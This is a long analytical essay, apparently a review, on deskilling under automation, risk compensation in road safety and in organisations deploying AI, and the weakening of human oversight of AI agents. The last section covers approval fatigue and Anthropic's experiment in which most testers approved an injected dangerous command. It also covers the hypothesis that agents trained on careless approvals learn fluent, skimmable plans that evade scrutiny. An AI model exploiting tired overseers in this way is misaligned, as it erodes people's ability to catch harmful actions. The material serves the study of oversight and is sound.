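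A similar division between skills appeared among airline pilots before modern AI. Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots' manual skills remained largely intact under automation, but their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next declined. However, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a later aviation study as showing that heavy automation had diminished manual skills too. The 2014 study suggests that hospitals should test radiologists' judgement on difficult images as well as their routine detection.

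New tools don't always erode skill. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which students who used calculators became better at calculation and problem solving. They hypothesize that generative AI might differ because it composes the answer as well as doing the arithmetic. Calculators leave the student to decide what to calculate, so these studies are more relevant to an AI that measures a tumour than to one that drafts the whole report.

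### How often the system must be available

Losing a skill doesn't matter much if people rarely need it. Suppose a system improves performance by *b* points while it is on, and people perform *l* points worse while it is off than they did before it arrived. If it is on in a share *a* of cases, the average change is:

a × b − (1 − a) × l

This is positive when:

a > l / (b + l)

If the gain is 3 points with the system on and the loss is 6 with it off, the system must be on in more than two thirds of cases to improve average performance. A clinic that used it in half of its cases would lose 1.5 points on average. A hospital whose AI was on in 98% of cases would gain about 2.8 points, because outages would subtract only 0.12.

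Both numbers must be measured against a baseline from before the system arrived. If a hospital compares cases with and without the AI after a year of use, it measures b + l rather than b, because unaided performance has already declined. In the Polish study, detection with the AI was 2.9 points higher than detection without it over the same period, but 3.1 points lower than unaided detection before the AI arrived. At face value, the AI brought no gain, and no level of availability would make up for the loss. The confounders make that conclusion unsafe, but a hospital without the earlier figure would have no reason to consider it.

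Budzyń and colleagues raise the same concern about randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy. A meta-analysis of 20 such trials found that AI increased detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the doctors in those trials hadn't become worse at working unaided, this is the true gain. If detection later fell by 6 points in colonoscopies done without AI, doctors would need to use AI in 43% of colonoscopies for the gain to offset the loss. If their unaided detection had already fallen by the full 6 points during the trials, the true gain would be only 2.1 points, and they would need to use AI in 74%.

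The formula also gives every case equal weight. Aircraft automation may hand back control in an emergency, when a pilot's mistake is most dangerous. If errors in unaided cases are ten times as harmful, the threshold for a gain of 3 and a loss of 6 rises to 60/63, or about 95%. A hospital can sometimes reduce this harm by postponing routine scans during an outage, so that radiologists read only the urgent ones unaided.

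Availability can also drop abruptly if a supplier withdraws a product or goes out of business. Staff must then handle every case unaided, and their performance may suffer until they regain their skill or the hospital buys a replacement. An average based on a year of ordinary outages would leave out this risk. Bainbridge's argument also implies that the loss in unaided performance may grow as the system becomes more reliable. The hospital should therefore measure that loss at the availability it actually has.

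### When people need the skill to supervise

High availability protects less against the effects of deskilling if users need the skill while the system is running. For example, a radiologist has to be able to recognise a faint fracture to notice that the AI has missed it. As radiologists lose that ability, more of the AI's errors reach patients' doctors, and the benefit of using the AI shrinks.

Let *s* be the number of points by which lost skill reduces the gain while the system is on. The threshold becomes:

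a > l / (b − s + l)

| Loss in supervision (s), with b = 3 and l = 6 | Availability needed |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 67% |
| 1 point | 75% |
| 2 points | 86% |
| 3 points or more | No availability is enough |

In the last row, the hospital would be no better off than before it bought the AI, even if the AI never had an outage. An organisation that plans only for outages will miss this loss, because it occurs while the AI is running normally.

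If the AI alone performs better than the radiologist ever did, with or without its help, the hospital might accept the loss of the radiologist's skill, as most offices accept that staff no longer do long division. The hospital would still need another way to find out when the AI had become worse, such as comparing its reports with patients' later diagnoses.

Radiologists who check AI drafts less carefully also catch fewer errors, even if they have kept their skill. To distinguish this from deskilling, the hospital could give them a set of AI drafts and tell them that many contain errors. If they then catch as many as they did before the AI was introduced, they still have the skill and have been checking less carefully. If they search hard and still miss the errors, they have probably lost the skill.

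### Practice without the system

Bainbridge suggested a period of manual control in each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend a similar practice in medicine, with scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI off. They also advise hospitals to track performance with and without AI as separate indicators.

Time without the AI may not be enough to preserve doctors' unaided skills. In the Polish study, doctors worked without it in 648 of the 1,382 procedures in the second period, or 47%, and their unaided detection still appeared to fall. If the cause was lower effort, doctors might spend additional unaided days just waiting for the AI to return. They may also need to learn what they missed, which an ordinary unaided procedure rarely reveals.

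Practising unaided on real patients also puts them at risk. With a gain of 3 points and a loss of 6, expected performance is 9 points lower on each case that the hospital moves from aided to unaided work. Moving 10% of cases would lower the average by 0.9 points, unless the practice restored enough skill to compensate. A radiology department can avoid this risk by using old images with known diagnoses, which also let it show radiologists their mistakes. Colonoscopy is harder to practise this way because the doctor has to move the camera as well as interpret the picture.

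### Hints and feedback

Giving hints instead of answers has the best evidence among remedies for learners, mainly from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues. But in that experiment, the version that gave hints only prevented a loss and didn't make students better than those without AI. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker students and made them more dependent on the system. Students can also get around the restriction by opening another chatbot.

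Maier and colleagues therefore tried to change what people asked for without restricting the assistant. After each problem, some participants saw a short message describing how much help they had requested and what this meant for their practice. The messages roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer and raised the odds of solving a test question by about half. The evidence for the second effect is borderline, because the test was one-sided and the interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.98 to 2.33. The group that received only these messages solved 67% of the test questions, close to the 65% solved by people who practised without AI.

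Rewarding people for doing the work themselves reduced their use of the assistant but didn't improve their test scores. Some participants earned 10 points for a correct answer they had worked out alone or with general guidance, but only 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value, so a stronger incentive might have worked better. Still, a hospital that simply rewards radiologists for using the AI less could lose some of the AI's benefit without preserving any skill.

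Hints suit training better than routine work. A hospital that buys an AI to draft reports won't want it to respond with a hint, such as a question about the left lung. It could give trainees a version that gives hints, or withhold the AI from them until they can read images unaided. But in the Norwegian study, the AI helped the less experienced doctors most, raising their detection by 7.6 points. If a hospital withholds the AI, trainees may become better doctors for later patients but miss more in their current ones, unless an experienced colleague also checks their work.

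### Attempting the task first

Asking people to attempt a task before they see the system's answer keeps them in practice, and the patient still benefits from the AI. Wu and colleagues recommend interfaces that encourage a first attempt or delay help. Their own evidence is that people who spent more time working alone improved more, but this could be because people who learn well also prefer to work alone.

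The radiologist doesn't need to do this for every scan. The hospital could hide the AI's draft for one scan in ten until the radiologist had recorded a reading. This would take a tenth of the time needed for a full first reading of every scan, and would give the hospital a regular record of unaided performance. That record might not accurately reflect the radiologist's skill, because people may try less hard when they know a second opinion is coming, as the mammogram experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues suggests. The hospital could compare these readings with a few from sessions in which the radiologist knows there will be no AI. A large gap would suggest lower effort, while low scores on both, compared with scores from before the AI arrived, would suggest lost skill and a need for practice.

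## Risk compensation and how much of a safety gain it takes back

A hospital whose radiologists stay careful and well practised can still lose part of the AI's benefit if its managers respond to fewer errors by scheduling more scans. Researchers have studied this kind of response mainly in road safety, and they have argued since the 1970s over how much of a safety gain drivers take back.

### Peltzman and Wilde

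From the 1960s, US regulators required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety equipment. The economist Sam Peltzman used accident data from 1947 to 1972 to estimate what would have happened without these rules. Vrolix recounts in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (2006) that Peltzman found no effect on the death rate, an increase in accidents that damaged property, and a shift of some of the burden of accidents from drivers to pedestrians. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman described the evidence as broadly consistent with drivers taking somewhat more risk.

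Peltzman explains risk compensation as a trade-off. Fast or careless driving saves time or gives pleasure, but it raises the driver's chance of dying. A safer car reduces that added risk, so drivers go faster. They may still end up safer than before, because the extra speed can offset only part of the safety gain. The theory predicts which way behaviour will change but not by how much.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982 with a theory called risk homeostasis. Wilde argued that people have a target level of risk and keep comparing it with the risk they perceive. If driving feels less risky than their target, they drive less cautiously until the perceived risk matches it. Under this theory, a safety measure has no lasting effect on the accident rate unless it changes the target itself.

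If better brakes halved the risk of an accident at a given speed, Peltzman's theory would be consistent with accidents falling by half, by a tenth or not at all. Wilde's theory predicts that they would return to about their old level.

### The size of the effect

Let *r* be the expected harm per unit of activity if people behave as they did before, and let *a* be the amount or intensity of the activity. Total harm is:

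H = r × a(r)

If *a* rises by *e*% for each 1% fall in *r*, a 1% fall in *r* changes total harm by about (*e* − 1)%. For larger changes, *a* is proportional to *r*^(−*e*), so harm is proportional to *r*^(1 − *e*).

If *r* halves and *e* is 0.5, activity grows by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. Harm falls to 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.71 of its old level, a reduction of 29%. An engineer who assumed unchanged behaviour would have predicted a reduction of 50%.

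| e | Change in activity when r halves | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no compensation) | None | −50% |
| 0.25 | +19% | −41% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 (complete compensation) | +100% | None |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

Wilde's theory implies that *e* is about 1 in the long run, while Peltzman's does not specify a value. *e* can also be negative, for example if fastening a seat belt reminds drivers that they might crash and makes them more careful.

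An estimate of *e* is the logarithm of the factor by which activity grew, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which risk fell. If an AI cuts the risk per scan by 20% and the hospital then does 10% more scans, *e* is log 1.1 / log 1.25, or about 0.43, and harm falls by 12%. Activity must be measured in units proportional to harm. If crash risk were proportional to the square of speed, a 10% increase in speed would count as a 21% increase in *a*.

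The formula assumes that people know the true risk, but they respond to the risk they perceive. Suppose the AI lowers the risk per scan by only 10%, while managers believe the maker's claim of a 50% reduction. If *e* is 0.5, they schedule 41% more scans, and harm rises by 27%. An exaggerated safety claim can therefore increase harm even where compensation would normally take back only part of the safety gain.

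Painted pedestrian crossings seem to have had a similar effect. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Leonard Evans (1991) describes a five-year American study in which cars hit 177 people at 400 painted crossings and 31 people at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but after adjusting for this difference, cars still hit about twice as many people there. The paint probably made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful.

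### Seat belts

Other economists soon challenged Peltzman's result. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and found some compensation, but far too little to cancel the benefit of the equipment. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" and said his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the response.

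Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to research showing that belts and safer designs greatly reduced deaths among people in crashes. But that research can't settle the question by itself, because it covers only people who have already crashed and so can't show whether belts made crashes more likely.

Laws that require people to wear seat belts provide a better test. A belt does nothing for a pedestrian, so a rise in pedestrian deaths after such a law suggests that drivers have become less careful. Vrolix summarises two of the larger studies:

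- Harvey and Durbin examined monthly figures for Britain, which made belts compulsory in 1983. Casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists.
- Evans and Graham (a different Evans) compared 50 American states from 1975 to 1987. Deaths among people in cars fell by about 8%. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a car for another offence, deaths rose by about 9% among pedestrians and 14% among cyclists.

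Harvey and Durbin warned that other causes might explain the increases in Britain. Pedestrians and cyclists are a smaller group than car occupants in many countries, so subtracting one of these percentages from another doesn't give the net effect. Evans and Graham concluded that their results contradicted risk homeostasis, because the laws saved lives inside cars.

Cohen and Einav (2003) improved on much of this work by using data on how many people in each American state actually wore seat belts. They found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than regulators had estimated, and found no significant evidence that it encouraged careless driving.

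Researchers can observe drivers directly in experiments. In one that Vrolix describes, people drove go-carts around a track with and without seat belts. Those who started without a belt and then put one on drove faster. In a Dutch study on a 105 km motorway route, drivers who normally didn't wear belts also sped up when they had to wear them, and a follow-up found that they drove closer to the car ahead. A new belt wearer may therefore behave differently from someone who has always worn one.

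Leonard Evans nevertheless judged that compensation for belts is close to zero and that belts may even make drivers slightly more cautious. Together, the studies support a small *e* for people inside the car, but they disagree about whether belts increase the risk to people outside it.

### Anti-lock brakes

Drivers seem to compensate more for anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can still steer while braking hard. Leonard Evans cites a German forecast that fitting the brakes to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

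In the best-known test, Munich taxi drivers were randomly assigned cars that were identical except that some had anti-lock brakes. Without random assignment, riskier drivers might have chosen the anti-lock brakes and made them look dangerous. Vrolix reports that the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and forced other people to take sudden action more often.

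If the brakes would have cut crashes by 10 to 15% with unchanged driving, and crashes didn't fall, *e* was about 1. But accidents are rare, and a single taxi company may have too few to rule out a real reduction of 10%. The evidence from driving style that drivers compensated is therefore stronger than the evidence from the accident count that they compensated completely. Sagberg and colleagues found that Oslo taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes left a shorter gap (2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 without), which also suggests compensation, although the researchers hadn't assigned the brakes at random.

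Later crash data produced a mixture of gains and losses:

| Study | Where anti-lock brakes seemed to help | Where they seemed to do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gerrish, five US states, 1992–93 | 32% lower risk of hitting the car ahead on wet roads | 30% higher risk of being hit from behind on wet roads; 23% higher risk of hitting a moving car ahead on dry roads |
| Farmer and colleagues, General Motors cars | Fewer crashes that killed people outside the car | 24% more crashes that killed people inside it |
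| Delaney and Newstead, Australia, 1987–98 | Fewer collisions with other vehicles | 36% higher risk of running off the road |

In Australia the gains and losses cancelled out. That doesn't prove that drivers compensated fully, because some of the losses may have other causes. A car that stops faster is more likely to be hit by a following car with ordinary brakes, however carefully its driver behaves. Anti-lock brakes may also let a driver who swerves in panic steer off the road, when locked wheels would have kept the car sliding straight on. Hertz found large increases in several kinds of single-car crash in 1995, but by 2000 only the increase in rollovers remained statistically significant. Drivers may also have needed time to learn how the brakes worked.

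Farmer's result also differs from the pattern Peltzman described, because people outside the car gained. An assessor who assumed that risk compensation always harms bystanders would have looked for the harm in the wrong group.

*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* observes that most tests have found compensation, but that they used totals for states or whole countries. Such totals can't show whether the drivers who got the safer equipment were the ones who changed their behaviour. The Munich experiment could, so it deserves more weight than its size suggests.

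### Whether people hold risk constant

Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply, then returned to their old level within about a year. Drivers evidently took more care while the roads felt dangerous. But any theory would predict the return to normal once people got used to the change, because driving on the right is no more dangerous than driving on the left.

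Leonard Evans offers better evidence against a constant level of risk. In the United States, deaths per kilometre were more than 900% higher in 1921 than in 1988, and more than 800% higher on some rural roads than on urban motorways. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour, but converting the figures to that measure would not remove such large differences. Drivers also face far more risk at junctions than between them, and can do little to even it out.

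A defender of Wilde's theory can reply that the target level of risk has fallen since 1921 and differs between roads. As Vrolix notes, critics object that Wilde never explained how to measure the target. If researchers can infer the target only from the accident rate, no accident rate could contradict the theory.

Wilde's remedy was to lower people's target level of risk by rewarding them for avoiding accidents. In an article in the International Labour Organization's encyclopaedia, Wilde describes two American mines with such schemes. Over 11 and 12 years, the days lost to accidents fell to about 11% of their earlier level in one mine and about 2% in the other. These results suggest that incentives can work, although rewards may discourage workers from reporting injuries. The results don't favour homeostasis over Peltzman's theory, because people should respond to a reward for safety under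 either theory.

Drivers can offset a safety gain completely without aiming for a fixed level of risk. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safer Formula One cars left the number of driver casualties unchanged, on average, from 1963 to 1973. A racing driver gains a great deal from going slightly faster, much more than most commuters do, so Peltzman's theory would predict a large response.

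### When compensation occurs

In a 2000 lecture, Hedlund, a specialist in injury prevention, set out four conditions for predicting whether people will compensate. If any is missing, compensation is unlikely.

| Condition | Anti-lock brakes | Steel beams inside car doors | A more accurate X-ray AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visibility:** people notice the measure | Drivers feel the brakes work | Most drivers don't know about them | Managers see fewer errors |
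| **Effect:** it changes the task or how safe people feel | Stopping is easier | No change | Drafts need fewer corrections |
| **Motivation:** people gain by changing their behaviour | Taxi drivers can finish trips sooner | Drivers would like to save time | More scans shorten the waiting list |
| **Control:** people are free to change | Police enforce few limits on driving style | The same | Managers set the quota |

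The beams don't meet the first two conditions, and Leonard Evans knew of no case in which a measure that road users couldn't see had produced a measurable response. He also found little response to measures that make a crash less deadly but no less likely, such as seat belts. Drivers get frequent feedback about their brakes but almost none about how well they would survive a crash. The evidence on airbags is more mixed. Vrolix describes research in which cars with airbags had more injury claims than before, while Sagberg and colleagues found more compensation for anti-lock brakes than for airbags.

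People may also take more of the risks that a safety measure doesn't protect against. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in a laboratory task where it offered no protection. If this result holds outside the laboratory, an organisation with one good safeguard might become careless about unrelated risks. But this is a single experiment, and it didn't test people managing an organisation's risks.

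Hedlund's four conditions are better at predicting whether people will compensate than how much they will. An assessor can still use them to decide where to measure compensation first. With an X-ray AI, all four conditions hold for the managers, who set the quota and benefit from raising it.

### Lost safety and lost welfare

A smaller safety gain isn't always a loss to the people concerned. A driver who uses better brakes to get home sooner may value the saved time more than the extra safety, and in Peltzman's theory usually still ends up somewhat safer than before.

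Drivers who go faster in safer cars save time, but pedestrians don't share that benefit. According to Cafe Hayek (2006), an economics blog, if Peltzman's original result is correct, some of the harm from making cars safer falls on pedestrians and cyclists. A Cato Institute article on safety regulation gives two grounds for regulators to intervene: people misjudge a risk, or the people making the decision don't bear it. The second ground applies to pedestrians, and both could apply to patients.

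If the AI halves the risk per scan and the hospital scans twice as many patients, the same number come to harm, so *e* is 1 and there is no overall safety gain. Each patient still faces only half the earlier risk. The hospital has probably made good use of the AI if the extra patients would otherwise have waited months for a diagnosis, but if they didn't need a scan, it has exposed them to harm without any benefit.

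An assessor should therefore report harm per scan, total harm and who gains from the extra scans. Partial compensation is also a poor reason to withhold a safety measure, because harm still falls when *e* is below 1 and people judge the risk correctly. *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on drugs that prevent HIV infection, rejects risk compensation as a framework in that field and calls Peltzman's result erroneous.

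### Organisations that use a safer AI

An organisation can use up a safety gain by giving the AI more work, wider permissions or less supervision. More work is the simplest case, because *a* is then just the number of tasks.

An error can do more harm when an AI agent has wider permissions. Suppose an agent that handles invoices makes a harmful error in one task in 1,000, and each error costs $100 because the agent can approve only small payments. An update reduces errors to one in 4,000, and the company lets the agent approve larger payments, so each error now costs $1,000. The error rate has fallen by 75%, but the expected cost per 1,000 tasks has risen from $100 to $250. A dashboard that showed only the error rate would not show this increase. If *a* includes the size of the payments, *e* is about 1.7.

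Cutting the staff time spent on each task can change both the number of tasks done and the risk of each one. Suppose an improved X-ray AI makes 10 errors per 1,000 scans instead of 20, and the hospital raises the quota from 10 scans an hour to 14. With less time for each image, the radiologist catches 70% of the AI's errors instead of 80%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors per 1,000 scans | 20 | 10 |
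| Errors that escape per 1,000 scans | 4 | 3 |
| Errors that escape per 100 hours | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The two changes together cancel the improvement, even though each scan is still safer than before. Either change alone would have left at least half of the improvement.

There seems to be almost no direct evidence of how large *e* is for organisations that use AI. To estimate it, researchers would need to measure the error rate, workload, permissions and staffing before and after an improvement, ideally also in similar organisations that didn't get the improvement. A rise in workload alone is weak evidence of risk compensation, because it can have other causes, as it probably did at the Polish colonoscopy centres.

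The evidence from roads can't provide a value of *e* for organisations either. Drivers who compensate risk their own lives, while a manager who raises a quota mostly risks other people's, which suggests that organisations might compensate more. But regulators, insurers and professional rules can restrict a hospital more tightly than police restrict a driver. Until someone measures *e*, an assessor could calculate total harm for values from 0 to 1.5 and see whether the decision to deploy changes within that range.

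### Whether safety knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Developers may compensate too. If researchers find a way to make a powerful AI safer, a developer might release a system it would otherwise have held back.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled this for two rival states. Each state gradually learns more about a technology and chooses in each period whether to wait, use a weaker version it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version offers a better chance of winning but also a higher risk of a disaster that hurts both sides. Each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster, and a state that waits long enough learns to use the technology without any risk.

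In one of their examples, one state is ahead and the rivalry is fairly mild. What the states do depends on how likely the most powerful version is to cause a disaster each time a state uses it:

- Below about 17%, both states always use the most powerful version they have.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can afford to wait.
- Above about 20%, both can wait, and if the one behind catches up, they use the weaker version.

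A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to use versions that they had been avoiding, which would raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Near these thresholds, *e* is far above 1. Once the risk is below 17%, further advances help, because both states are already using those versions. Safety research is also more likely to help when the rivals are bitter enemies, because they would have used the dangerous version anyway.

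The sudden jumps occur partly because states in the model choose among only a few versions of the technology. States that could choose from a continuous range would probably change course more gradually. Stafford and colleagues also assume that, where several outcomes are possible, the states settle on the least dangerous. But their main results held when they changed the model in several ways, including allowing more than two competitors, limiting a disaster's harm to the state responsible, and removing the level of knowledge at which the technology becomes perfectly safe.

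Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by a team that includes all three researchers. In that model, competition can erase the whole benefit of a safety advance, but total risk rises only if the advance works at every level of performance and the winner emerges in a particular way. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. The two models differ, so this doesn't refute *Safety Not Guaranteed*, but it suggests that the more alarming result, a rise in total risk, depends on details nobody has measured.

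The argument applies only to developers that are withholding a system or permission because it is dangerous. If a company already releases the most capable system it can build, a safety advance gives it nothing more to release. An assessor could ask a company which systems or permissions it is withholding and what result would lead it to release them. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share an advance until it reduces the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. They don't conclude that safety research is generally harmful.

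### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, present a broader argument that doesn't need anyone to become more reckless. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Their argument about AI has four premises:

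1. AI will certainly suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to the conclusion that people shouldn't make AI safer. They discuss several ways to avoid this conclusion, which most people reject.

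One response is to deny that failure is certain. Suppose a safety measure would make the first failure three times as deadly. It would still reduce expected deaths if it cut the chance of that failure from 100% to below a third. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this much, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and because near-perfect safety requires precision, whereas an AI can do damage without it. They add that even if safeguards kept pace on average, a temporary lapse would eventually cause a disaster. These are reasons to expect failures, but they don't show that a catastrophic one is certain.

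Another option is to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this faces the same obstacles, and that some damage, such as deaths, can't be undone. They concede that some measures, for example handles fixed to the rock, would both help the climber go higher and let her slow her fall, so she might be better off with them.

A third objection is that later failures matter too, not just the first. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but it reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. They answer that these attacks are independent, whereas an early AI failure might make a later one less likely.

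This answer seems to expose the argument's weakest point. A fall ends the climb, but AI development might continue after a failure that killed 10,000 people. Letting an early failure happen would help only if people then stopped or became much more careful. Yet Cappelen and colleagues also argue that people and institutions are slow to apply lessons from failures. If so, the early disaster would do little to prevent the later one, and the world would suffer both.

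The third premise is also true of only some safety measures. A technique that makes a model reliable enough for a company to build a more powerful one may work like chalk, which improves a climber's grip and so lets them climb higher. A test that a model must pass before it gets wider permissions can keep those permissions limited, provided the company is willing to act on a failed result.

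## Supervising AI with the help of AI

When an AI relies on human checking, the person is one of its safeguards, and that safeguard weakens as the person's skill or attention fades. Better brakes, by contrast, still work after drivers adapt to them.

The hospital could buy a second AI to read the first one's drafts and flag those that look wrong. This is an example of AI-assisted oversight, in which people supervise an AI system with the help of AI that summarises, criticises or flags its work. The second AI may find errors that the radiologist would miss. But if it is usually right, the radiologist may stop looking closely at drafts it hasn't flagged.

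### How oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents makes people worse at it, partly because the user wants to finish a task but also has to judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue.

Most of the actions an AI agent asks people to approve are harmless, so people get used to approving them and stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's programming agent, calls this approval fatigue. Over time, people also lose practice at the underlying task.

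Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents partly by how rarely users disapprove. A tired overseer may approve a plan because it reads fluently. If the developer counts this approval as a success, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Overseers would then find it harder to stay critical.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. Attentive overseers reject 40 of the harmful actions and approve the other 960 actions, 10 of which are harmful. Tired overseers reject only 10 harmful actions and approve the other 990, 40 of which are harmful. The approval rate has risen from 96% to 99%, so the agent appears to have improved, but training on the tired overseers' approvals would reward four times as many harmful actions.

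Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and report no experiment of their own. Their evidence is stronger for some steps than for others:

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| People stop reading approval requests closely | Accounts from users and developers |
| Prolonged use of automation erodes skill and critical thinking | Studies by other researchers, many of them on older automation or chatbots |
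| Experienced programmers take shortcuts when they supervise agents | Research in which they assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests |
| Careless approvals enter training and make agents harder to oversee | Inference from research on models that flatter their users |

Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, and cite no developer that trained an agent on careless approvals and then found it harder to supervise. They also mention that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. This would weaken the loop by making human approvals matter less, but it would also remove a human check on what the models learn.

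One of the three alternative views they answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. Search engines and agents do differ in this way, but the difference doesn't show how large or lasting the effects are, and neither do the self-reports and the study of brain activity during essay writing that the paper cites.

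Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. But they point out that explanations only help people who still have the attention to read them, and that no interface can make up for an exhausted or unqualified overseer. They therefore also want organisations to schedule breaks, rotate staff and make sure the person approving an output doesn't benefit from its approval. They concede that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

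The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can reliably make AI do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown developers can do this, and that training on human preferences can't replace oversight if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers to accurate ones. This is a good argument for having some check now, but it doesn't show that a person has to do the checking, and a person who approves nearly everything provides little protection.

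### Approvals and interruptions of coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people's supervision of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

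Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but Anthropic didn't measure whether users caught the agent's errors. The company suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that some of the shift may reflect the product's default setting, which made new users approve every action. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually keen, and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

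Interruptions are also a poor measure of errors caught. Anthropic's AI classified 32% of them as supplying missing technical context or corrections, but it attributed another 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that no longer stops for approval can take more actions in each turn. Users could therefore interrupt more turns while stopping a smaller share of harmful actions.

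Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment that measured how often people catch dangerous commands. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do programming tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

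The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue and suggests that attention can fade within a single session. But unless the study randomized how many requests each tester saw before a dangerous command, differences between testers could explain part of the decline.

The testers weren't protecting their own files, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with the automated check, a change it made the default for many customers in August 2026. Neither point seems likely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but the figure for people working on their own projects may be higher than 13.6%.

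If the true figure is near that low, users who stop approving each action lose little protection. They may even gain some if they spend that attention on something more useful. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the agent's plans. They are evidently reading the plans, though some may reject one because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

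The new strategy is better largely when people can undo the damage. Programmers can usually test code and discard it before release, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already emailed a customer. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface appear irreversible. If agents asked for approval only before these actions, a person would face about 8 requests per 1,000 actions and could consider each one properly. This would work only if the system could recognise irreversible actions, and Anthropic's estimate relies on an AI to classify them.

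Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. These reviewers will have had less practice than those who approved every action, but the experiment suggests that approving every action is a poor way to train reviewers.

### The competence shadow

AI can also narrow what a supervisor looks for. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, considers engineers who list the ways a product could hurt someone. Suppose an AI drafts the list for a robot that cares for elderly people. The draft covers collisions and mechanical failures but omits what might happen when a person with dementia doesn't understand a warning. An engineer who starts from the draft may never think of this hazard. Siddique calls this narrowing the competence shadow, and attributes it to four mechanisms:

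| Mechanism | Value that Siddique assumes |
|---|---|
| **Scope framing:** engineers look for the kinds of hazard already in the draft | 80% of possible hazards remain within reach |
| **Attention:** engineers check the draft instead of searching beyond it | 30% of their effort goes into new searching |
| **Confidence:** engineers doubt hazards that the AI didn't list | They keep 70% of these findings |
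| **Time:** managers shorten the schedule because the AI works quickly | 60% of the original time remains |

Multiplying the four values gives about 0.10. An engineer who would find 85% of hazards unaided therefore finds only about 8.6% of those the AI missed. If the AI finds 65% of all hazards, the two together find:

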